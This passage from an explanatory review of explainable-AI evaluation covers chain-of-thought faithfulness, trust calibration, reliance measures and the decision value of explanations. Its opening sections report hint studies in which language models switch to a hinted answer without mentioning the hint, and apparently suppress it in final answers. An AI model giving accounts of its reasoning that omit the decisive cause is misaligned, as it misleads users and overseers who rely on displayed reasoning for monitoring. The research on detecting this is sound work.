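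Barez and colleagues set four requirements for faithful reasoning. Replacing any step with its opposite has to affect the answer. The answer has to depend on the stated steps, not on something the model leaves out. The reasoning has to include every critical cause. The steps should also be valid, but this requirement is less strict, because a faithful explanation of bad reasoning has to include the bad reasoning.

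Researchers often test these requirements with hints. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the displayed reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

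*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with little relation to model size. The kind of hint had a larger effect. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a professor's opinion. When the hint was that the model itself had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, the rate fell to 35.5%.

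The percentages depend a lot on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests the increase may reflect more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Changing the automated marking procedure raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same responses. The safer conclusion is that every model sometimes failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

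It also matters which text the user reads. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing the information, though a final answer may omit it because the answer is short. Many users never see the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares vendors' documentation, OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default. A summary can also leave out the decisive factor.

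### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test doesn't distinguish incomplete explanations from inaccurate ones. A short text can't report everything that happened inside a large network, so it may leave out the hint and still be accurate in what it does report.

The hint test, run on three fairly small models, classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. Replacing each of those unfaithful texts with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so the models had been using at least some of the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into models' reasoning and follows their effects, reports that the causal role of the reasoning varies with the difficulty of the task.

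Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to the same question. If a model omits a hint only because its explanations are selective, some of its responses should mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

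Their distinction is sound, and it is a good reason not to treat the hint test as a complete measure of faithfulness. But it does little to help a user who reads one response and can't know that another attempt would have mentioned the hint. The test with three dots is also limited, because it can show that the text affected the answer even if the text leaves out the main cause. An account of the bail system that left out race would be incomplete in this way, and race was what the students most needed to know about. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they count including critical causes as part of faithfulness.

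The dispute has practical consequences because many researchers already use displayed reasoning as an explanation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique. In 21.7% of all the papers, and 40% of the 35 medical ones, a central claim depended on the reasoning being a true account of what the studied model did. They support keeping displayed reasoning for communication and monitoring, but want researchers to test its faithfulness before relying on it as an explanation.

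### Stating what an explanation promises

Some of these disputes arise because nobody has said what the explanation is supposed to do. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* (Natarajan, Binns and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the developers of each explanation method, like the developers of an AI system, should state a contract. The contract would specify what users can rely on the explanation for, and researchers would judge the method by whether it fulfils the contract.

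For example, refused loan applicants may rely on one method to tell them what to change, but should not expect it to reveal errors in the bank's model or identify the most important features. Natarajan and colleagues think that the lack of contracts has also made criticism less useful. Critics have faulted Shapley values and counterfactual explanations for failing to guide people's actions, but the inventors never clearly said the methods were meant to do so.

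A contract stating what the bail explanations were meant to do would make clear what was wrong with them. Their rules give the same output as the system for about 98% of defendants like those in the data, so they meet a contract that requires only this agreement. They fail one that requires them to identify the features the system uses. Fidelity is the right test for the first contract, and faithfulness for the second.

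Natarajan and colleagues set out the proposal in a short paper without an experiment, and it has two weaknesses. Developers could promise very little and then claim success, and readers may ignore the terms. The researchers in effect gave the law students a contract when they told them that the explanations showed only correlations, but most of the students who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the system anyway.

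### Faithful explanations that readers misread

An explanation can accurately report what a system used and still leave users with a false belief. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found this problem in a design that many researchers considered faithful by construction. In this design, a selector picks out a few words from a text, such as a film review. A predictor then receives only those words and classifies the text, for example as positive or negative. The program shows users the selected words as its explanation, and these are the only words the predictor used.

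The meaning of the highlighted words may not have led to the decision, though users will assume that it did. During training, the selector could learn to highlight commas in positive reviews and full stops in negative ones, and the predictor could learn to classify reviews by which punctuation mark was highlighted. The highlights would then be faithful but, in Jacovi and Goldberg's phrase, "functionally useless". To find out whether highlights could carry such a code in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate model to predict the program's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. For one program that classified film reviews, its predictions were correct 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The positions therefore carried information about the decision, though this does not prove that the predictor relied on them.

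The selector can also make the decision itself, for a reason the explanation doesn't show. Suppose a reviewer writes that a film about the history of Iran was interesting but that they were disappointed by its short length. The selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and pass only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor would then also classify the review as negative, and the user would see a sensible explanation that omits the real cause.

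Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a faithful explanation must also match the behaviour that people infer from it. They suggest a different order, in which the program first decides from the whole text, then selects words to highlight as evidence for that decision, and finally checks that those words alone lead to the same result. Users are then right to take the highlights as supporting evidence.

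Researchers can test what a system did without asking for opinions, but they have to study people to learn what an explanation leads readers to believe. They could do this without measuring trust, by asking readers to predict the system's output on new cases, including pairs of defendants who differ only in race. Readers of the misleading bail explanations would have expected the same decision for both defendants in every pair, and some of those predictions would have been wrong.

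## Judging explanations by whether trust follows trustworthiness

The third standard judges an explanation by whether people's trust follows the system's trustworthiness. A clinician can understand an accurate explanation of the melanoma program and still accept its diagnoses as often as before. If many of those diagnoses are wrong, the explanation has not helped her patients.

This standard was arguably the original purpose of explainable AI, since DARPA wanted users to know when to trust a system. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, point out that an explanation can help people recognise correct outputs or wrong ones. They find that researchers tend to stress the first use and neglect the second, even when those researchers' own examples show an explanation exposing a fault.

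### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues give the most precise version of this standard, based on their idea of a contract, the behaviour that a user counts on. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A program might keep the contract "diagnose most moles correctly" but break the contract "be equally accurate on all skin colours".

Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues define this causation through intervention, so a user's trust is warranted if someone could, in theory, change it by changing the system's ability to keep the contract, and unwarranted if it would stay the same whatever happened to that ability.

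Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a program with a polished interface. Good interfaces and good predictions often go together, because a team with a large budget can afford both. Suppose a user trusts the program's predictions because the interface impresses her. If the predictions got worse and the interface stayed the same, she would trust the program as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted. If she trusts it because it has predicted well, worse predictions would lower her trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

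Wischnewski and colleagues also list a human-like appearance and a good reputation as sources of unwarranted trust, because neither makes a system more reliable. They are right about appearance, but a good reputation can warrant trust. Jacovi and colleagues' definition requires that reliability affect the reputation, not the reverse. If a program is well known among dermatologists because it has caught melanomas that they missed, trust based on its reputation is warranted, but not if it is well known because of an advertising campaign.

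An explanation can help even in their other main example, a classifier that is right only half the time. In an invented illustration, a bank's program predicts whether each of 100 applicants will repay a loan, and 50 of its predictions are correct. An explanation then reveals that the program depends almost entirely on how long applicants have been in their current job. The loan officer checks past cases and finds that relying on time in the job works well for employees and badly for the self-employed. The program is right about 45 of the 50 employees and only 5 of the 50 self-employed applicants. She can now accept its predictions for employees, and she could even reverse those for the self-employed and be right 45 times out of 50.

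Jacovi and colleagues say that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its wrong ones. They add that an explanation showing these patterns makes the system itself more trustworthy. That is true if the explanation counts as part of the system. Otherwise, it is simpler to say that the program was always able to keep the contract "be right about employees", and that the explanation let the officer find this out.

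### Trust based on reasoning and trust based on results

A patient may trust a doctor because she supports her advice with respected studies or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses. Similarly, Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system intrinsic when it comes from the system's reasoning and extrinsic when it comes from its behaviour.

Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand how the system actually reasons, and that this reasoning match her existing idea of good reasoning. A clinician who learns that the melanoma program responds to irregular borders and uneven colour may gain intrinsic trust, because she looks for the same signs. A person with no medical training would not, however simple the explanation, because he doesn't know which signs should matter. Some expectations require no expertise, though. Almost anyone would agree that a program should not classify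 a text by counting its commas, so an explanation that rules this out gives even a layperson some reason to trust the program.

The second requirement makes intrinsic trust only as good as the user's expectations. Suppose the program has found a real sign of melanoma that dermatologists don't know about. A faithful explanation would show it relying on something that seems irrelevant, and clinicians would trust it less, even though the sign is one reason it performs well. Clinicians could also trust a program too much because it looks for all the textbook signs, even if it combines them badly. Reasoning that matches expectations is therefore evidence of trustworthiness, but someone still has to find out how strong that evidence is for each system.

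For extrinsic trust, the user needs evidence about the system's results. Jacovi and colleagues describe three ways to get it. An expert can examine the system and vouch for it, people can watch how it performs in actual use, or developers can run it on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. In each case the user is trusting the evaluation, so the evaluation has to be trustworthy too. If a test set contains no lesions from the soles of the feet, a high score on it is no reason to trust the program with such a lesion. An advantage of test sets is that developers can design them for a particular contract. To support the contract "do not discriminate by race", for instance, they can compare results on two large groups of people of different races.

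The loan officer needed the explanation to identify which input to look into, and the past cases to learn where the program's use of that input led to correct predictions. Jacovi and colleagues consider explanations uniquely suited to producing intrinsic trust, though people disagree about whether users need intrinsic trust when a good record is available.

### Changing the system to see whether trust changes

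Nobody can tell whether trust is warranted just by asking users whether they trust the system. Jacovi and colleagues suggest a test based on their definition:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change the system's real quality, for example by damaging it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more trust changes, they say, the more of it was warranted.

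Researchers who run this test with and without an explanation make much the same comparison that Miller recommends, and in both cases a good explanation of a bad system lowers trust. If they secretly replaced the melanoma program with one that responds to ink marks, heat maps that lit up around the ink should make clinicians trust it less. Jacovi and colleagues accordingly list greater distrust of an untrustworthy system among the aims of explainable AI. They think developers should want this result even for their own products, because a flawed system can still be useful to people who know what not to use it for.

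The test also shows that an explanation can make trust warranted only if its content would have been different for a system that broke the contract. An empty explanation such as "this diagnosis is the most likely one" reads the same whether the program is excellent or useless, so any trust it adds would remain if the program changed from one to the other. The misleading explanations of the bail system had the same fault for the contract "do not use race". They would also have fitted a system that really did rely on defendants' court records, and the law students could not tell the two systems apart.

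The size of the change is less informative than it looks. Suppose the original program is right 90% of the time and its replacement 60%, and researchers ask three groups of clinicians what percentage of the program's diagnoses they expect to be correct.

| | Before the change | After the change | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's real accuracy | 90% | 60% | |
| Group 1 expects | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
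| Group 2 expects | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Group 3 expects | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

Group 2 estimates accuracy correctly both times. Group 1 notices the change but still overestimates the worse program by 25 points. Group 3 badly underestimates the worse program, which is right more than half the time. The group would still get the best score if a bigger change always meant more warranted trust, because its estimate falls the most.

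In the 96 papers Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, the most common way to measure calibration was to check whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. A positive result shows that users can rank the two systems, but they may still trust both too much or both too little. Other studies measured how strongly trust changed with reliability, and one team warned that people whose trust is very sensitive to these changes may overreact.

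Researchers can avoid this by asking about trust in the same units as performance, as in the table, or by working out in advance how much reliance would be ideal. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand any of them to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the best number of images to hand over for an aid of a given reliability. Handing over 18 images, for example, counted as too much trust, and 10 as too little. The drawback is that people may hand over images just to save work.

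### Problems with the definition

Trust can match a system's performance by luck. Suppose a clinician believes that all medical software is right about 80% of the time, and the melanoma program happens to be right 80% of the time. Her estimate is accurate, but she would have given the same estimate for a program that was right half the time.

Jacovi and colleagues accept the related result that trust in a good system can be unwarranted. If the program with the polished interface also predicts well, the user who trusts it for its looks will not be let down. Mehrotra and colleagues would call her trust appropriate, because they define appropriate trust as a belief about the system's trustworthiness that matches its actual trustworthiness, whatever produced the belief. Their example is a shopping website that wins people's trust with an attractive design.

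The difference between the two definitions matters when the hospital installs a new version of the program or starts using it on a different kind of patient, because only warranted trust can be expected to adjust. For today's patient, it is enough that the clinician's trust is at the right level, whatever the reason. An evaluation that measures trust once, with one version of the system, can't distinguish trust that would adjust from trust that happens to be at the right level.

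A more serious difficulty is that the definition requires only that trust could in theory change. Almost anybody's trust would change if the system became bad enough. Even the user who loves the interface would lose faith in a program that diagnosed melanoma in every photograph. If that is enough to make her trust warranted, then nearly all trust is warranted. The definition also doesn't specify which way trust must change. A program could get worse and at the same time begin to describe its diagnoses more confidently, so that users trust it more. The change in quality would then have changed their trust, but in the wrong direction.

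Timing can also affect whether the three-step procedure counts trust as warranted. Suppose a hospital trusts a program because an independent laboratory tested it last year. If the program had been worse then, it would have failed the test, and the hospital would not trust it now. By this reasoning, the trust is warranted. But if researchers secretly damage the program today and question the hospital's staff tomorrow, the staff will trust it as much as before, since nobody has repeated the test. The procedure will then count their trust as unwarranted. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* may have been in a similar position, if years of good navigation had earned the trust that they kept after the fault.

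These cases are reasons to make the definition more specific rather than give it up. Anyone who claims that an explanation produces warranted trust should say how large a loss of quality users would notice, how soon they would notice it, and whether their trust would move in the right direction by about the right amount. It would be impressive if users of a melanoma program noticed within a week that its accuracy had fallen from 90% to 80%, but not if they noticed only obvious errors.

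### Average and case-level calibration

Instead of comparing better and worse systems, researchers can compare correct and incorrect outputs from a single system. In an experimental design Miller describes, they choose cases in which they already know whether the system is right, and see whether people treat its correct and incorrect outputs differently. This applies the idea behind the three-step test without damaging the system.

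Trust can be calibrated on average or case by case. Average calibration means that a person's overall level of trust matches the system's overall performance, as when someone thinks a program is right 80% of the time and it is. Case-level calibration means accepting the system's correct outputs more often than its wrong ones. A person can have average calibration without case-level calibration, for example by knowing that one output in five is wrong but not knowing which.

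Researchers usually measure case-level calibration with two error rates. The overreliance rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that users accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of its correct outputs that they reject.

In an invented test, a system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly. Four similar groups of users see its answers, one with no explanation and the others with explanation A, B or C.

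| | Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | All outputs accepted | Underreliance rate | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 12 | 82 | 12.5% | 60% |
| A | 78 | 18 | 96 | 2.5% | 90% |
| B | 70 | 6 | 76 | 12.5% | 30% |
| C | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% | 80% |

Users trust the system most when given explanation A, if acceptance is a fair sign of trust. They accept 96 of the 100 outputs, so a developer who wanted people to use the system would choose A. But these users also accept nine out of ten wrong outputs, so they have almost stopped checking.

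With explanation C, users accept 80% of the correct outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, so their choices don't depend on whether the system is right. They would do as well by rejecting every fifth output without reading it. Explanation C still looks ideal on average, because the system is right in 80 cases and users accept 80 outputs.

Explanation B has the best case-level calibration. Its users accept 87.5% of the correct outputs and 30% of the wrong ones, a difference of 57.5 percentage points. The difference is 27.5 points with no explanation, 7.5 with A and zero with C. Users trust the system less overall with B than with no explanation, and B would rank last in a study that measured only acceptance.

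On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, so the table also shows how many cases each group gets right: 78 with no explanation, 80 with A, 84 with B and 68 with C. Users given A get more cases right than users given no explanation because they accept eight more correct outputs and only six more wrong ones. Whether A is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

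The poor result for C shows that acceptance rates can mislead as a measure of average calibration. Suppose users can't tell which outputs are wrong and would be right less than 80% of the time on their own. Their best policy is to accept everything, which gives them 80 right answers out of 100. If they instead accept 80% of outputs at random, to match the system's accuracy, they can expect only 68, because they reject 16 correct outputs to catch 4 wrong ones. Users' beliefs about how often the system is right should match its accuracy, but how often they follow it need not. To measure average calibration, researchers should ask people how often they think the system is right.

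Studies need to report both error rates. Suppose a general warning that the system makes mistakes leads users to accept only 35 of its correct outputs and 6 of its wrong ones. The overreliance rate is 30%, as good as B's, but users also reject more than half of the correct outputs. Visser and colleagues similarly argue that lowering trust as a whole reduces appropriate reliance as well as overreliance. People need to be able to find reasons not to rely on the system in the particular cases where it is wrong. Visser and colleagues suggest treating distrust as a separate attitude, a kind of vigilance that can coexist with high trust, as in "trust but verify". They acknowledge that researchers have done little to test this idea.

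A combined figure can hide the same problem. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants were no better at overriding wrong advice (40% did so without explanations and 37.7% with them). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance.

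The counts also don't show how an explanation works. B might accurately describe the system's reasoning and so let users spot bad reasons, or it might be like the imaginary heat map, which is always unfaithful but looks sensible only when the classifier is right. Someone who judges explanations only by case-level calibration has to accept that heat map as a good explanation.

### Taking account of what users would have decided anyway

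Even B's good figures don't prove that anyone relied on the system. When a clinician and a program both classify a mole as harmless, she may have followed the program or reached the same conclusion on her own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases from its measures of reliance for this reason.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with the problem by asking people to decide twice, once before seeing the system's output and once after. They then calculate two measures, using only the cases where the first decision differed from the output.

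Relative AI reliance = (cases in which the user was wrong, the system was right and the user switched) ÷ (all cases in which the user was wrong and the system was right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases in which the user was right, the system was wrong and the user did not switch) ÷ (all cases in which the user was right and the system was wrong)

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The first is how often people whose initial answer was wrong switch to the system's correct advice. The second is how often people whose initial answer was right keep it when the system's advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues report the measures as a pair rather than a sum because an explanation may improve one and not the other.

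The 100-case table is not enough to work these out because it leaves out users' first decisions. Two quite different groups of users could have produced the same row for explanation B.

| | Group that learns from the system | Group that ignores the system |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, where the system is right | 60 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Right at first, where the system is wrong | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
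| Wrong decisions that the system corrects | 10 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 100% |
| Right at first, all cases | 74 | 84 |
| Right at the end, all cases | 84 | 84 |

Both groups end up agreeing with 70 of the system's correct outputs and 6 of its wrong ones. The first group gained ten right answers from the system, while the second never changed an answer, so the system made no difference to its results. Explanation B may have made the system seem so unreliable that people ignored it. This would protect them from its errors, but it would be a questionable success for an explanation.

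Schemmer and colleagues also set a threshold. Reliance counts as appropriate when people who use the system do better than they would alone and also better than the system would alone:

P(human with AI) > max(P(human), P(AI))

P is performance, measured here as the percentage of right answers. The first group passes because 84 is more than both 74 and 80. The second fails because it already scored 84 without help. With explanation A, users get 80 cases right, the same as the system alone, so A fails however well its users could do by themselves. This threshold is demanding. A hospital might reasonably be pleased with an explanation that raised its clinicians' score from 74 to 79, but since the system alone scores 80, the hospital would then have to ask why it needed clinicians for that task.

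The first decisions also help distinguish errors the system caused from errors users had already made. In both groups, all six wrong outputs that users accepted matched their first decisions. The ordinary overreliance rate counts these as six failures, although the system didn't cause anyone to abandon a right answer. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters ethically, because being misled by a system is worse than making a mistake one would have made without it.

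Researchers have not settled on one method. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that count only whether people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, ten that use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two that use a third scheme. The third scheme keeps every combination of first decision, output and final decision, and classes the system's influence as beneficial or harmful. Unlike Schemmer and colleagues' approach, it includes the case where a clinician wrongly calls a mole harmless, sees the program agree, and keeps her decision. This case matters because an explanation that makes a shared mistake look well founded could stop her from asking for a second opinion, and Schemmer and colleagues' measures would not detect that.

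Asking for a first decision may also change what it is meant to measure. A clinician who has already committed to an answer may be less willing to accept the program's diagnosis than one who sees it along with the photograph, as many would in practice. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used the two-step procedure, so their results may not apply to workplaces where people see the output straight away.

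### What a fair score has to allow for

Some errors are impossible to detect from any explanation. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could recognise, from random errors, which do not. If the melanoma program fails because of ink marks, a heat map can reveal the failure. If it fails because a melanoma and a harmless mole look the same in a photograph and differ only under the microscope, no explanation of how the program used the photograph will reveal which diagnosis is wrong. A low score for case-level calibration may therefore be due to the kind of errors the system makes rather than to the explanation. This is a problem when comparing scores from different studies, but not when comparing several explanations of the same system on the same cases, as in the 100-case example.

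It helps to separate people's general willingness to follow a system from their ability to tell good outputs from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a definition that does this, and argues that the usual idea of appropriate reliance lacks a proper statistical basis. In the example, A mostly increases willingness, since its users accept more outputs, both good and bad, while B improves users' ability to tell them apart.

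Single scores that blend the two can go badly wrong. Miller describes one that Philipp Schmidt and Felix Biessmann proposed:

T = I(Yₕ, Yₐ) / I(Yₕ, Y)

Yₕ stands for the user's answers, Yₐ for the system's and Y for the correct ones. I is mutual information, which measures how much one set of answers reveals about another. A score of 1 is supposed to mean perfect calibration, a higher score too much trust and a lower score too little. But a user who accepts all 80 correct outputs in the example and catches all 20 wrong ones can score far below 1. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the system errs equally often on both, this user's answers share one bit of information with the correct answers but only about 0.28 bits with the system's, so T is 0.28. By this measure, the user trusts the system far too little, despite making no mistakes. Miller also cautions that the score measures agreement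 rather than reliance.

People can also use a system appropriately while misjudging its accuracy. Mehrotra and colleagues imagine a driver called Mary who doubts that her GPS is accurate but uses it anyway, because she doesn't know the way. The GPS works well, so a count of accepted outputs would show no problem. But Mary's opinion of the device is mistaken, and she may well stop using it as soon as she sees a familiar landmark. An explanation that corrected her opinion would help, but the counts wouldn't show the benefit until then. A study can detect both mistaken beliefs and inappropriate reliance if it asks people how likely each output is to be correct and also records whether they accept it.

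All of these measures require knowing which outputs are correct. Researchers can arrange this in an experiment, for instance by using photographs of moles that a laboratory has already examined, but it is harder when the output is a page of text. Raees and Papangelis note that most of the measures depend on a single right answer that the user either accepts or rejects, whereas generated text often has no fixed right answer and may be partly correct. Researchers could divide a summary of a patient's records into statements, check each one against the records, and record which ones the reader believed. They would still have no simple way to score a true but misleading statement, or an important fact that the summary left out.

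## Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

A clinician's trust in the melanoma program affects her patients only through her decisions, such as whether to remove a mole. On this view, trust is at most a means, and an explanation is valuable to the extent that it improves a decision. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this idea into a method of measurement, which they revised in 2026. They complain that researchers promote explanations for the sake of "understanding" and "trust" without naming a decision that the explanations would improve.

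By this standard, a clear and accurate explanation can be useless. Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* gives an example from the Stanford medical researcher Nigam Shah, in which an algorithm predicts that a patient will die within 24 hours. It is too late to treat the patient, so clinicians need to call the family whether or not they know which symptoms led to the prediction.

### The parts of a decision

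Hullman and colleagues ask anyone who proposes an explanation method to describe a decision that it should improve. Their example, a physician deciding whether to perform a biopsy, has four parts.

- The state is the fact that the physician doesn't know: whether the patient has the disease.
- The actions are the options: perform the biopsy or don't.
- The utility is a number for how good each action is in each state. Here it is 0 for a biopsy on a patient who has the disease, −100 for a biopsy on a patient who doesn't, and −10 for no biopsy.
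- The signal is everything the physician can see before choosing: information about the patient, the program's prediction and the explanation.

With these numbers, a biopsy has an average utility of −100(1 − p), where p is the probability of disease. That is better than −10 only when p is above 90%. A physician who followed this rule would not biopsy a patient with an 85% chance of disease, which would be disastrous for melanoma. The example is only an illustration, and the 2026 version of the paper uses different numbers, but it shows how much the decision depends on the choice of utility.

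### Three measures of what an explanation is worth

The first two measures use an imaginary ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how often each signal occurs with each state and always picks the action with the highest average utility. R(...) is the average utility this reasoner achieves with the information in the brackets.

The best possible gain is R(input) − R(nothing), the improvement from being able to look at each patient. With no information about individual patients, the ideal reasoner can only choose whichever action is better on average and apply it to everyone.

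People may already capture much of that gain by themselves. The rest is R(human judgment and input) − R(human judgment). To calculate it, researchers collect people's unaided judgments and work out how much better the ideal reasoner could do with those judgments and the input than with the judgments alone.

The third measure is how seeing the explanation affects real people's decisions. Researchers run an experiment and subtract the average utility of decisions made without the explanation from the average utility of decisions made with it.

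Hullman and colleagues illustrate the first two with house prices. Knowing a house's age, building material and number of bedrooms reduced the ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. When the reasoner already had people's price estimates, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points. An explanation that helped people make better use of those facts could therefore reduce error by much less than 24.2 points.

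The measured effect is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse. It can also exceed the best possible gain if people without the explanation do worse than someone who treats every case alike, because the ceiling applies to how good the decisions can become rather than how much they can improve.

The team's medical example uses chest X-rays. Blood tests showed which patients had a heart problem, and the researchers imagined a physician deciding whether to order an invasive procedure. A procedure on a patient with the problem scored 1, an unnecessary one scored 0, and doing nothing scored a fixed amount in between. The best possible gain is how much higher the ideal reasoner's average score would be with the X-rays than without them. A larger gain leaves more room for an explanation to help. The second measure is less reliable in this example because the radiologists never faced this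 decision, and the team inferred their judgments by applying rules to their written reports.

The researchers considered three types of explanation for the X-ray program: SHAP values, feature weights from a similar method called LIME, and pairs of earlier cases, one with the same prediction and one with the opposite prediction. The best possible gain is the same for all three because, as Hullman explains in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability*, it depends on the task and not on the explanation method. People can still obtain more of that gain with one type than with another.

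### Proposition 1

The ceiling doesn't depend on the explanation because of a result that Hullman and colleagues call Proposition 1. It concerns explanations computed only from the input and the output, as most feature weights and heat maps are. Write x for the input, ŷ for the output, z for the explanation and s for the state. The proposition says that

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

so an ideal reasoner who has the input and the output gains nothing from the explanation. The reasoning is short.

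1. The explanation is a fixed function of the other two, z = E(ŷ, x). Anyone who knows the function and has x and ŷ can work out z.
2. Seeing z therefore tells the ideal reasoner nothing new about the state: p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ).
3. With the same probabilities, the same action is best, so the average utility is the same.

The formal proof uses a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal just by processing another, the processed signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision. The reasoner can produce (x, ŷ, z) from (x, ŷ) by calculating z, and can recover (x, ŷ) by discarding z, so the two sets of information must be worth the same.

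The same argument applies to the output. The program computes its diagnosis from the photograph, so an ideal reasoner who has the photograph doesn't need the diagnosis either. This doesn't make diagnostic programs useless, because the proposition is about a reasoner who needs no help. It also assumes that this reasoner has the whole input. If the melanoma program used a laboratory result missing from the clinician's screen, an explanation that mentioned the result could tell even an ideal reasoner something new.

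### Why explanations can still help people

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze task to show the gap between people and ideal reasoners. A person has to say whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A program answers "yes" and highlights a path. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from the highlighting, because the path is already in the maze. A person, however, might need several minutes to find a path but only seconds to check one.

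Fok and Weld conclude that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Feature weights seldom let people do this. For example, a judge who knows that a bail program gave weight to a defendant's age still can't check whether the defendant will reoffend.

Hullman and colleagues think explanations might help two kinds of imperfect reasoner in other ways. The first misses some of the information in the input. For example, a clinician may overlook a mole's irregular border until an explanation outlines it. The second has the right information but makes mistakes in acting on it, perhaps under time pressure. A clinician of this kind can compare the explanation with what she knows about melanoma, judge how likely the program is to be right, and weigh its diagnosis accordingly. Someone who knows nothing about moles could not make this comparison, so he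 would need an explanation that gives something like the probability that the diagnosis is correct.

The two positions differ less than they appear to. Hullman and colleagues show that an explanation can help without allowing verification, but not that this happens often. Fok and Weld mostly generalise from experiments in which this didn't happen.

### What to make of a study that finds no effect

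An explanation may fail to improve decisions in an experiment because it is bad, because there was little to gain, or because people were already using the relevant information. Hullman and colleagues recommend calculating the first two measures before testing the explanation on people. If either is small, the experiment can't reveal much about the explanation.

A related problem affected an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Hullman and two other researchers (2024), re-analyzes the data. The program was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reasoner, choosing between the program's answer and a participant's for each review, would barely have beaten the program alone. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether explanations help people and programs do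 better together than either does separately.

Experimenters can also make results impossible to interpret by giving participants one goal and scoring them on another. If participants try to be right as often as possible, but the researchers later count a missed fake as five times worse than a false alarm, sensible choices will look like mistakes. Hullman says that user studies often have this flaw or don't tell participants how they will be scored.

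Researchers can also use the calculations to design better explanations. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to direct people's attention to what they had missed. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with a program's estimate. They disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altered the scales, so participants could make little use of them. One program used all six. Participants who saw only its estimate reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points, and those who also saw SHAP values reduced it by 5.88. A third group, who saw SHAP values with highlights on the features through which the program could add most to human judgment, reduced it by 6.94 points.

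The standard explanation made no real difference, while the one designed around gaps in people's knowledge gained about a point. With a second program, which was about as accurate but used only the four features people could understand, the highlighted version reduced the error by just 5.31 points. The researchers call the study a proof of concept because they created the knowledge gap themselves, whereas in a hospital someone would first have to find out what clinicians are missing.

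### Where better decisions and better calibration part

Improving case-level calibration often improves decisions, but either can improve without the other. In the 100-case example from the discussion of calibration, explanation A made users worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, yet they got 80 cases right instead of 78.

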